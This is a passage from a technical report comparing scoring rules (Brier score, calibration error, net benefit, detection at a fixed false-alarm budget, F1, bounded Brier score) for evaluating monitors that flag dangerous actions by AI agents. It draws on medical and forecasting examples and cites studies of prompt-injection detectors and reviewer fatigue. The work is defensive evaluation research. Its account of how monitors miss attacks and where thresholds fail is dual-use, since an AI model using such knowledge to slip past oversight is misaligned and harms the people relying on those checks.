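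*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts and replies. In addition to ECE, it reports the share of cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers but did poorly on both measures. Among the invented monitors, B makes 40 of these high-confidence errors, D makes 75, and A and C make 100 each. The added measure succeeds where ECE fails because, for these monitors, the errors it counts are all dangerous actions scored below 10%, which someone who intervenes at 10% would miss.

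### Splitting the Brier score

An evaluator can split the Brier score to measure calibration and discrimination separately. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan do this with isotonic regression, which recalibrates the scores on the assumption that a higher score never means less danger. The procedure sorts the cases by score and puts each in its own group. It merges a group with the next one up if the lower group has a higher share of dangerous cases, and repeats this until the shares never fall as the scores rise. Each case's new probability is the share of dangerous cases in its group. The groups also serve as the bins of a reliability diagram, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them.

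The evaluator then calculates three Brier scores: one for the original probabilities, one for the recalibrated probabilities, and one for a forecast that gives every case the base rate. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast beats the base-rate forecast. Uncertainty is the base-rate forecast's own score, which is the same for every monitor on the same data. Together,

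Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

| Monitor | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00950 | 0 | 0.00040 | 0.00990 |
| B | 0.00818 | 0 | 0.00172 | 0.00990 |
| C | 0.00915 | 0.00097 | 0.00172 | 0.00990 |
| D | 0.00744 | 0 | 0.00246 | 0.00990 |

The split correctly shows that C separates actions as well as B does and only needs recalibrating. It also reverses the AUROC order of the three calibrated monitors, putting D first and A last.

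In the Niamey data, the European weather centre's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the average frequency of rain every day. Their miscalibration was 0.066 and their discrimination was 0.044. A simpler forecast based on past climate had a better Brier score, 0.234, but lower discrimination, 0.032. The European forecasts therefore contained more information about rain, and their main fault was miscalibration, which recalibration could address. However, the sample was only 86 days, and the method fits the recalibration to the same days it scores, which tends to inflate both miscalibration and discrimination.

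### Where the full range misleads

D has a better Brier score than B (0.00744 versus 0.00818, where lower is better), although B has the lower average cost for overseers with thresholds between 10% and 25%. The Brier score is twice the expected cost R(c) averaged evenly over all cost ratios from 0% to 100%, and D has a lower expected cost than B at every ratio above 20%. Half of that range applies only to overseers who think a false alarm is worse than a miss. That view may be sensible when the response is to ban a user, but hardly when it is to take a second look at an agent's command.

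Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, found the same problem in forecasts of solar flares. They plotted each forecaster's loss against the threshold, a plot called a Murphy curve. The US agency NOAA had lower losses than the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold, so NOAA does better on every proper score, and an evaluator can rank the two without knowing anyone's threshold. But the Korean curve crossed Trinity College Dublin's. Dublin's forecasts were better for thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones were better above 50%. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193), but Dublin's would be the better choice for anyone who acts at 10% or 20%.

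Another full-range score wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Dublin did better on the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, because the Korean agency had given a probability of zero to something that happened and so received an infinite penalty. An evaluator who uses a full-range score doesn't have to state how much different errors matter, but choosing between two such scores still implies a view on that.

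### The dispute in medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) made this objection in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, using an example from cancer surgery. Surgeons want to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, which it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does little harm, while leaving cancerous nodes in place allows the cancer to return, so it makes sense to operate even when the probability of spread is as low as 5%.

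Assel and colleagues compared the Brier score with net benefit per patient, which weights each false positive by the odds at the threshold. They applied both measures to a sensitive test, a specific test, and several versions of a risk model with an AUROC of 0.75. The sensitive test catches 95% of spreads and correctly clears 50% of other patients, while the specific test catches 50% and clears 95%. In the results below, a positive test counts as a probability of 100% and a negative test as 0%.

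| Scenario | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests | Specific 0.140, sensitive 0.410 | Specific 0.098, sensitive 0.169 |
| No test | Treat nobody 0.200, treat everyone 0.800 | Treat nobody 0, treat everyone 0.158 |
| Tests against a model that overestimates risk | Specific 0.140, model 0.171, sensitive 0.410 | Specific 0.098, model 0.158, sensitive 0.169 |
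| Two miscalibrated models | Underestimates 0.154, overestimates 0.171 | Underestimates 0.148, overestimates 0.158 |

In each scenario, the option that is worse for these patients gets the better Brier score. However, some of the contrast comes from treating decisions as forecasts. A surgeon who operates on everyone doesn't believe that every patient's cancer has spread. Without a test, the honest forecast is 20% for each patient, which has a Brier score of 0.16. Because 20% is above the 5% threshold, this forecast justifies operating on everyone. The "no test" scenario is therefore a weak objection to the Brier score.

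The comparison of the two tests has the same flaw, but correcting it doesn't remove the objection. A positive result on the sensitive test means a 32% chance of spread. When Assel and colleagues used such probabilities instead of 0% and 100%, the Brier scores moved much closer together, to 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one. Their net benefit calculations also assume that surgeons never operate after a negative result. But a patient with a negative result on the specific test has a 12% chance of spread, so a surgeon with a 5% threshold should operate anyway. That raises the specific test's net benefit from 0.098 to 0.158, the same as operating on everyone. The sensitive test's net benefit is still higher, at 0.169, even though its Brier score is worse.

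The Brier score penalises an overestimate and an equal underestimate by the same amount, but underestimates do more harm to people who act at low probabilities. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, while a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125. Someone with a threshold of 5% should act, but only the 25% forecast would lead them to do so.

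Hoessly defends the Brier score mainly against misreadings and mentions Assel and colleagues only in passing. One misreading is that a perfect model scores 0. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability can't predict each outcome, and for a fair coin the best expected score is 0.25. Because the best possible score depends on the outcome probabilities, scores from different populations are not comparable. The same warning applies to monitors of rare dangers. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a monitor that assigns every action a 1% probability gets a score of 0.0099, which looks nearly perfect even though the monitor doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

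Hoessly also shows that a low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration. Accurate forecasts for two patients with risks of 30% and 70% have an expected score of 0.210. Forecasts of 44% and 100% for two patients with risks of 20% and 80% have a slightly better expected score, 0.209, although they overstate the risk by 22 percentage points on average. Hoessly recommends comparing Brier scores only on the same population, estimating their sampling error, and reporting calibration measures and net benefit alongside them.

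That advice is compatible with what Assel and colleagues concluded. They say they don't oppose the Brier score in general, and they use it themselves in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide which test doctors should adopt, and nothing in Hoessly's paper refutes that objection. Assel and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't examine versions of the Brier score that weight errors by their consequences. Flores and colleagues later reworked their examples with a Brier score restricted to plausible thresholds, and its rankings closely followed those of net benefit at a 5% threshold.

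## The case for one operating point: detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, and net benefit in medicine

A team that has already chosen a threshold can count a monitor's catches and false alarms there and mostly ignore its performance at other thresholds. Two fields do roughly this. Computer security researchers fix the share of harmless cases that may raise an alarm and report how many attacks a detector catches within that limit. Medical statisticians fix the risk at which a doctor would treat and report the benefit of treating patients whose risk is above that level.

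### Detection within a false-alarm budget

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the security version as a constrained optimization problem. The evaluator chooses the threshold with the highest TPR among those that keep the FPR at or below α, the false-alarm budget.

The false-alarm budget usually depends on how much time reviewers have. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests attack detectors for industrial plants, considers a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. An FPR of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and an FPR of 1% means about 29. An operator might investigate three properly, but probably not 29. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, apply the same reasoning to monitors that watch AI agents for misuse, and report recall (TPR)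 at an FPR of at most 10%.

A well-known argument for this measure comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, which are used to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, imagine two such attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anybody. A real attack they tested was right 60% of the time on a balanced dataset but found no members at an FPR of 0.1%. They also object that more than half of that attack's AUROC comes from FPRs above 50%, where no attacker would operate.

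The argument applies only partly to monitors. A few certain hits are enough to breach privacy, but a monitor that catches only 0.1% of attacks, even with certainty, misses nearly all of them. The part that applies is that a detector can score well on average and still be useless. Gao trained a monitor on the internal activations of a small agent to predict whether it would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

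The choice of budget changes which of the four invented monitors comes first. Suppose the team must flag either all actions with the same score or none of them. At a 1% budget, monitors A, B and C can't flag anything, because the smallest group they could flag has an FPR of 19% for A and 1.4% for B and C. D comes first because it catches 25% of dangerous actions without any false alarms. At a 2% budget, B and C catch 60% and D still catches 25%. At a 20% budget, A catches everything. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detectors for agents that spend money, describes recall as "a function of the budget rather than a property of the detector".

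B and C tie because the evaluator sets each monitor's cut-off separately, at 30% for B and 8% for C. This comparison is fair if the overseers will also set each monitor's cut-off by counting alarms, but not if they act on the probabilities the monitors output.

Real monitors have coarse scores too. Pramod and colleagues asked language models to score agents' messages from 1 to 10. One monitor gave its top score to 63% of the harmless runs that contained a prompt injection (a malicious instruction planted in material the agent reads), so no threshold could meet the 10% false-alarm budget. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, two of three runs exceeded a 1% budget for wrongly blocked sessions, reaching 1.9% and 1.5%, because the next stricter cut-off would have blocked nothing.

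A big practical advantage of a false-alarm budget is that a team can set the cut-off using harmless cases alone. Gao calculates that the team needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, with the cut-off at the highest score among them, to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is within a 5% budget. The same formula gives 299 tasks for a 1% budget and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Most companies could collect that many in a day. But the guarantee holds only if later tasks resemble the ones the team used, and in Gao's test two cut-offs meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%.

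The team also has to decide what counts as one case. If a monitor checks each step of a task with an FPR of 5%, and its errors on different steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. For a reviewer who has to open the whole task each time, this per-task rate is the one that matters. For the same reason, two detectors with equal FPRs can raise false alarms at very different rates if one runs more often.

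### Why a fixed false-alarm rate is not a fixed cost ratio

Two teams with the same false-alarm budget may make very different trades between false alarms and misses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests language models that check other models' work. Showing the checker a detailed trace of how each answer came about cut its miss rate from 1.4% to 0%, but raised its false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, this means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. With this mix, the trace is worth having only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

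Now suppose only 1% of the items are flawed. The same change in the two rates prevents 0.14 misses per 1,000 items and adds about 208 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is almost 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Each prevented miss now comes with 99 times as many false alarms as before, even though the two rates are the same.

In general, someone with cost ratio c gains from a lower cut-off when

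(increase in TPR) ÷ (increase in FPR) > [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [c ÷ (1 − c)],

where π is the base rate. For the invented agent, with a base rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 11 for an overseer who acts at 10% and 33 for one who acts at 25%. Each extra percentage point of false alarms must bring in at least 11 more percentage points of dangerous actions for the first overseer, and 33 for the second. Flagging B's 200 actions instead of D's 25 gains 35 points of TPR for 1.4 points of FPR, a ratio of about 25. That is a good trade for the first overseer and a bad one for the second. A 2% budget would nonetheless select B for both.

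Fixing the FPR also assumes that false alarms are the error to limit. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends TPR at a low FPR when false positives are the worse error. When misses are worse, it fixes a low miss rate and measures the share of negatives that the attack correctly clears. Under that rule, A would be the best of the four monitors because it can catch every dangerous action and still clear 81% of the safe ones. B, C and D would have to flag everything to get their miss rates below 40%.

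Treating a budget as a hard limit makes most sense for a team that has three reviewers this month and can't get a fourth. Over a year the company could hire more, and then somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each catch, which is the question medical statisticians ask first.

### How a doctor's threshold becomes a score

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) wanted a measure that accounted for the consequences of errors but needed only the data used to test the model. They assumed that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how the patient weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed disease.

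*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how to find this risk by questioning a doctor, using the example of a biopsy for high-grade prostate cancer. Nobody would want the biopsy at a 1% risk of cancer and everybody would at 99%, so the questioner moves inwards from both ends until the doctor is unsure. Alternatively, the doctor might say they would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A 2% threshold would be too low for most people because the biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis. The guide also treats any threshold above 20% as unreasonable because the cancer is so dangerous.

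A threshold can also come from a treatment's known effects. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which just offsets the 1% risk of the side effect. The drug is therefore worth taking only above a 10% risk. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

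Once the threshold t is known, the formula is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where N is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. The result is in units of true positives, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven diseased patients in every hundred with no false alarms.

Net benefit is the expected cost R(c) in another form. With c equal to t,

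net benefit = π − R(t) ÷ (1 − t).

Therefore, at any one threshold, the model with the lowest expected cost also has the highest net benefit. The two measures have different zero points, since expected cost is zero for a perfect model and net benefit is zero for a policy of treating nobody.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with two lines for comparison. "Treat none" is a flat line at zero. "Treat all" starts near the base rate π at low thresholds, where false positives carry almost no weight, and falls to zero when the threshold reaches π. At higher thresholds it is negative, because the average patient's risk is too low to justify treatment. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve is above both lines. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* (2026), about a complication of surgery on the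 aorta, gives typical figures. At a 20% threshold, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in one validation set and 5.9 in another, while the net benefit of treating everyone was −4.0.

A reader of the plot first settles the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might have, then checks which option is highest across that range. A common mistake is to work backwards, noticing that a model does best between 30% and 40% and telling patients to choose treatment at those risks. The threshold depends on the harms of the two errors, which the model's performance doesn't affect.

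Comparing a model with treating everyone can change whether it seems worth using. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) discusses two published models that predict prostate biopsy results in men with a raised blood marker. The Sunnybrook model had an AUROC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the PCPT model had an AUROC of 0.61. A doctor couldn't tell from these facts whether the Sunnybrook model's better ranking made up for its worse calibration, or whether an AUROC of 0.61 was good enough. On the decision curve, neither model beat biopsying every man unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy, so for nearly all of them neither model was worth using.

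### Net benefit for the four monitors

The next figures give net benefit per 10,000 actions for the invented agent. Escalating nothing scores zero in every row.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61.2 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 25 | −102 |
| 10% | 0 | 44.4 | 0 | 25 | −1,000 |
| 15% | 0 | 35.3 | 0 | 25 | −1,647 |
| 20% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | −2,375 |
| 25% | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 25 | −3,200 |

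At a 10% threshold, for example, each of B's 140 false alarms cancels a ninth of a catch, so B's net benefit is 60 − 140 ÷ 9 = 44.4 catches. Escalating everything catches all 100 but raises 9,900 false alarms, which cancel 1,100 catches. Unlike a false-alarm budget, net benefit separates C from B, because it applies the threshold to the probabilities as the monitor reports them.

The net benefit curves of B and D cross at 20%. B has nearly twice the net benefit of D for an overseer who acts at 10%, but D has nearly twice that of B for one who acts at 25%. Both thresholds are in the band, so if an evaluator reports net benefit at only one of them, the choice of threshold determines which monitor scores higher.

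Sometimes no such conflict arises. *Comparison of three different tools for prediction of seminal vesicle invasion* (2012), a study of whether prostate cancer has spread to neighbouring glands, found that one tool had the highest net benefit and recommended it to surgeons. When the best option does change within the reasonable range, the 2019 guide usually concludes that the model's value is unproven, or that it is useful only to people with certain preferences. That is sensible advice about a new medical test, which doctors can decline to use, but it doesn't help overseers who must install either B or D. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) proposes averaging net benefit over the range instead.

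The guide also explains how to include the cost of running a model. The evaluator decides the largest number of cases worth testing to find one true case if the model were perfect, then subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. Suppose B is a large language model, and the overseers would run a perfect version of it on at most 2,000 actions to catch one dangerous action. B's net benefit then drops by 1/2,000 per action, or 5 per 10,000. At a 10% threshold, it falls from 44.4 to 39.4, which is still well above D's even if D costs nothing to run.

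### Why F1 ranks tests badly

F1 is another measure taken at a single cut-off, and machine-learning papers report it often. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + misses).

*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares the F score with net benefit for four hypothetical cancer tests. A fifth of the patients have cancer, and most doctors would do a biopsy once the risk reaches 5% to 10%.

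| Test | Sensitivity (TPR) | Specificity (1 − FPR) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 0.116 | 0.111 | 60% |
| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 0.163 | 0.144 | 51% |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.169 | 0.146 | 48% |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 0.176 | 0.151 | 48% |

The specific test has the highest F1, although it misses 40% of cancers and has the lowest net benefit at both thresholds. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.111, the same as giving everyone a biopsy.

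This happens because F1 has its own threshold. Flagging more patients raises F1 only if the share of those extra patients who have the disease exceeds half the current F1. Starting from the specific test, that share must exceed 30%. Switching to the extremely sensitive test adds 4,220 biopsies per 10,000 patients and finds 780 more cancers, which is 18% of the added biopsies. The switch therefore lowers F1, even though a doctor with a threshold of 10% would make it.

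This hidden threshold depends on the test and the population, and the evaluator can't choose it. Monitors B and D both have an F1 of exactly 0.40 at any threshold in the band, so their hidden threshold is 20%, the one point where their net benefits are equal. The two monitors are equally good only for an overseer who acts at 20%, but an evaluator using F1 would rate them equal for every overseer in the band.

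A more general version, Fβ, lets the evaluator give recall more weight than precision, but Assel and Vickers found no β that stays right when the base rate changes. Setting β to 3 ranks the tests correctly when 20% of patients have cancer. When 12.5% do, it ranks the extremely sensitive test above the merely sensitive one, although the latter has a slightly higher net benefit at a 10% threshold. Hardly anyone adjusts β. Assel and Vickers searched a medical database and found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score". Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for AI monitors because misuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic, which inflates precision.

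### The dispute over confidence intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether a decision curve needs confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that the intervals generally do more harm than good. Their example is a hypothetical model that predicts high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men, about a quarter of whom have the disease. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine in every hundred men an unnecessary biopsy without missing any more cancers.

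The 95% confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. Researchers would need four or five times as many patients to exclude zero fairly reliably. At a threshold of 7.5% they would need about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 might not be enough. But a doctor still has to decide about the next patient, and according to Vickers and colleagues, the doctor should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage is uncertain. In their view, uncertainty matters when deciding whether to pay for more research. For that decision, they would estimate the value of the research or the probability that the model really is the best option.

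The paper also reports the opposing view of Kerr, Marsh and Janes that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially if nobody is currently treated, because adopting a model would then expose people to a new intervention. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody has published a worked example in which the intervals led to a better decision. But they also want to know how likely a model is to be the best choice, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a lack of statistical significance should block its adoption.

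For monitors of rare dangers, the uncertainty is large. At a 25% threshold, D leads B by 11.7 per 10,000 actions, with a standard error of roughly 7 to 10, depending on how many dangerous actions both monitors catch. A team with neither monitor installed loses nothing by choosing D. A team that already runs B should first subtract the cost of switching from D's lead, and might reasonably collect more data before switching.

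### When the team can't act on every alarm

Net benefit normally assumes that someone acts on every case above the threshold. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, drop this assumption. They call the benefit a hospital can achieve with its actual resources the "realized net benefit". In one of their examples, a model identifies patients who need intensive care, but only three beds are free, so part of the model's benefit is lost.

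The same limit can reverse the choice between monitors. Suppose the overseers act at 10% but can review only 50 of the 10,000 actions. B flags 200, all with the same score, so the team picks 50 of them at random. The team catches 15 dangerous actions and reviews 35 safe ones, and B's net benefit drops from 44.4 to 11.1. D flags only 25 actions, so its net benefit stays at 25. B is the better monitor only if the team can manage at least 113 reviews. D's users would have 25 reviews left over, but they shouldn't use them on the remaining actions, whose 0.75% chance of being dangerous is below the 10% threshold.

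Singh and colleagues also consider capacity limits that a hospital can relax. It might convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, which recovers some of the lost benefit but makes each false positive more harmful. The overseers might similarly borrow engineers from another team for any action with at least a 25% chance of danger. B's flagged actions qualify because each has a 30% chance. If the engineers review the other 150, and each of their false alarms cancels out a third of a catch instead of a ninth, they add 10 to B's net benefit. This brings it to 21.1, still less than D's net benefit without the extra engineers.

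Reviewers may also get worse gradually, well before they run out of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. The test set has 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. When the monitor escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only 64% of the actions. No real reviewers took part, so this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, and a different assumption would change the numbers. But if people do tire in roughly this way, each false alarm on a busy day also makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next real attack. The harm of a false alarm relative to a missed attack would then depend on how many other alarms the monitor has raised.

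## The case for weighting scores by decision thresholds

Monitor B has the higher net benefit for overseers who act at 10%, and monitor D for those who act at 25%. D has the better Brier score, but three quarters of that score's weight falls on thresholds above 25%, which none of these overseers would use. A threshold-weighted score is a compromise in which the evaluator decides how much each threshold matters and averages the expected loss R(c) with those weights. For these invented overseers, the weight could be even from 10% to 25% and zero elsewhere.

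Every proper score for a yes-or-no event, including the Brier score, is a weighted average of R(c), so weighting by decision thresholds is not an ad hoc compromise between two established measures. People who use the standard scores are also applying weights that they didn't choose.

### Why every proper score is an average of R(c)

The result began with exam marking. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill looked for ways to mark test answers given as probabilities, so that students would get the best expected mark only by reporting their honest beliefs. For questions with two possible answers, they found the formula that such a marking scheme must satisfy. Flores and colleagues credit Schervish, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), with recognising this formula as an average over decisions with different cost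 ratios.

Any such average is proper if none of its weights is negative. An overseer with cost ratio c acts when the monitor reports c or more, and acting has the lower expected loss when the true probability q is above c. Reporting q therefore leads to the better decision, and any other report either leaves that decision unchanged or makes it worse. Since this is true for every c, no other report can do better than q on the weighted average.

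The converse takes a little calculus. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for reporting p when the action is dangerous, and S(p, 0) the penalty when it is safe. The expected penalty is q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0). If the score is proper and smooth, this is lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero:

q S′(q, 1) + (1 − q) S′(q, 0) = 0.

Since this holds for every q, S′(q, 0) ÷ q always equals −S′(q, 1) ÷ (1 − q). Call their common value w(q). A small increase in the report at p then adds to the penalty for a safe action at the rate p w(p), and reduces the penalty for a dangerous one at the rate (1 − p) w(p). If a perfect report has no penalty, adding up these changes gives

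S(p, 0) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc and S(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc.

The first integral covers everyone with a threshold below p. They all act on the safe action, and each loses c. The second covers everyone with a threshold above p, who all ignore the dangerous action and lose 1 − c each. Averaging over all the monitor's cases gives

score = ∫₀¹ R(c) w(c) dc.

The weight w(p) can't be negative. When the true probability is q, the expected penalty changes with the report p at the rate w(p)(p − q), so a negative weight would reward a monitor for moving its report away from q. A more general version in scoringrules allows all the weight to sit on a single threshold, which gives another form of net benefit.

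### The weights behind the Brier score and log loss

A score's weight at threshold p is the slope of its penalty for a safe action, divided by p. The Brier penalty is p², whose slope is 2p, so its weight is 2 at every threshold. A weight of 1 at every threshold gives half the Brier score. For example, when a safe action is scored at 30%, the overseers with thresholds from 0% to 30% lose ∫₀^0.3 c dc = 0.045 in total, which is half of 0.3².

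Log loss is the other common choice. Its penalty is −ln(1 − p) for a safe action and −ln p for a dangerous one. The slope of the first is 1 ÷ (1 − p), so the weight at threshold c is 1 ÷ (c(1 − c)). This weight rises steeply towards 0% and 100%. Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together get about twice as much weight as those between 10% and 25%.

The two scores disagree sharply about the four monitors.

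| Monitor | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00950 | 0.0397 |
| B | 0.00818 | 0.0382 |
| C | 0.00915 | 0.0423 |
| D | 0.00744 | 0.0441 |

D has the best Brier score of the four but the worst log loss. Its 75 missed attacks matter a great deal to people who would act at a probability of 1% or 2%, and log loss gives those people far more weight than the Brier score does. A's log loss would be infinite, like that of the Korean flare forecasts, if one of the 8,000 actions it scores at 0% were dangerous.

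In this report, "threshold-weighted" scores put weights on the probability at which somebody acts. The phrase has a second meaning in forecasting, where the scores that scoringrules describes for rainfall or wind speed put weights on the size of the event, such as more than 50 mm of rain.

### The Murphy diagram

An evaluator can put off choosing weights by plotting R(c) against c, as was done for the solar-flare forecasts. The plot is called a Murphy curve, or a Brier curve in some machine-learning papers. The table gives points on the four monitors' curves, as costs per 10,000 actions.

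| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 41 | 41 | 74.3 |
| 3% | 57 | 43 | 43 | 72.8 |
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 90 | 67.5 |
| 15% | 85 | 55 | 85 | 63.8 |
| 20% | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 25% | 75 | 65 | 75 | 56.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues plot twice R(c), so that the area under the curve is the Brier score and the height at a threshold of 50% is the share of cases the forecaster gets wrong. They also prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as often as their ROC curves do. For instance, the ROC curves of A and B cross once, at a false-positive rate of 12%, and their Murphy curves cross once, at a threshold of 2.2%.

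The diagram also shows where miscalibration does harm. A calibrated monitor's curve has no jumps, because when its score equals someone's threshold, acting and not acting have the same expected loss. C's curve jumps from 48 to 92 at 8%, because everyone with a higher threshold ignores the 200 actions C scored at 8%, 60 of which are dangerous.

If one curve is lowest across the whole intervention band, the evaluator needs no weights. B's curve is lower than A's and C's throughout the band. But B's and D's curves cross at 20%, inside the band, so choosing between them means deciding how much each part of the band counts.

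### The bounded Brier score

The simplest choice is an even weight inside the band and none outside it. Flores and colleagues found a way to calculate the resulting average without drawing the curve. Take a band from a to b. First clip each probability to the band, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b. Then take the mean squared error of the clipped probabilities, and subtract the mean squared error that the true outcomes would get if they were clipped in the same way:

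bounded score = mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))².

The subtraction gives a perfect monitor a score of zero. Without it, a monitor that assigned a probability of 100% to a dangerous action would lose points because clipping lowers that to 25%.

With losses of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, the bounded score divided by b − a equals twice the average of R(c) over the band. The theorem in the latest version of the paper still omits the factor of two, although the proof in the appendix ends with it. The omission doubles every monitor's average, which doesn't change the rankings, but anyone converting the result into money would get twice the true cost. All the averages below are of R(c), calculated by dividing the bounded score by 2(b − a).

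For monitor B and a band from 10% to 25%, clipping turns the 30% scores into 25% and the 0.41% scores into 10%. Over the 10,000 actions, the squared errors total 172.5 for the clipped scores and 155.25 for the clipped outcomes. The difference is 17.25, or 0.001725 per action, and dividing by twice the band's width (2 × 0.15) gives 0.00575.

| Monitor | Average R(c), 10% to 25% | Cost removed, compared with no monitor |
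|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00825 | 0% |
| B | 0.00575 | 30% |
| C | 0.00825 | 0% |
| D | 0.00619 | 25% |

Flores and colleagues call the last column a skill score. It compares each monitor with a forecast that gives every action the base rate of 1%. Nobody in the band would act on that forecast. B scores highest, D is fairly close behind, and A and C have no value to these overseers. If a missed incident costs $250, B saves about $1,100 more than D per 10,000 actions.

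An even weight can represent either one threshold that the evaluator doesn't know exactly or many users whose thresholds differ. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) considers the second case. In its example, younger cancer patients might want surgery at a 10% risk of progression and older ones only at 20%, so a younger and an older patient who both have a 15% risk should get different treatment.

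When users have different thresholds, the average loss matters only if they have to share a monitor. Otherwise, teams with thresholds below 20% could install B and the others D. In this example, that would lower the average loss only slightly, from 0.00575 to 0.00560.

Flores and colleagues also give a bounded log loss, which clips the probabilities in the same way but spreads the weight evenly over log-odds. (Their printed formula has its sign reversed.) Within the band this changes little. The average threshold falls from 17.5% to 16.6%, and the losses become 0.0083 for A and C, 0.0057 for B and 0.0063 for D. Switching from the Brier score to log loss does not change the order over the band, though it moved D from first place to last over the full range. One more dangerous action among those that A scores at 0% would raise A's loss over the band by about 1% instead of making it infinite.

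### What a bounded score cannot detect

A score is strictly proper if the honest report is the only one with the best expected result. The bounded Brier score is proper but not strictly proper, because it clips reports below 10% to 10% and reports above 25% to 25%, so all reports below the band score the same, as do all reports above it. Inside the band, the honest report is still the only best one.

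Outside the band, the evaluator therefore learns only whether a monitor's scores fall on the correct side of it. Monitors A and C both get 0.00825, the same as a monitor that gives every action a 1% probability, although A correctly clears 8,000 actions and C only needs recalibrating.

The bounded score is also a poor target for training. Automatic training methods adjust a monitor in small steps, based on how each step changes the score. C's scores of 8% are below the band, where a small increase doesn't change the bounded score, so training would get no signal to correct them. Flores and colleagues propose using the score to choose among finished models, which a developer can first train on ordinary log loss.

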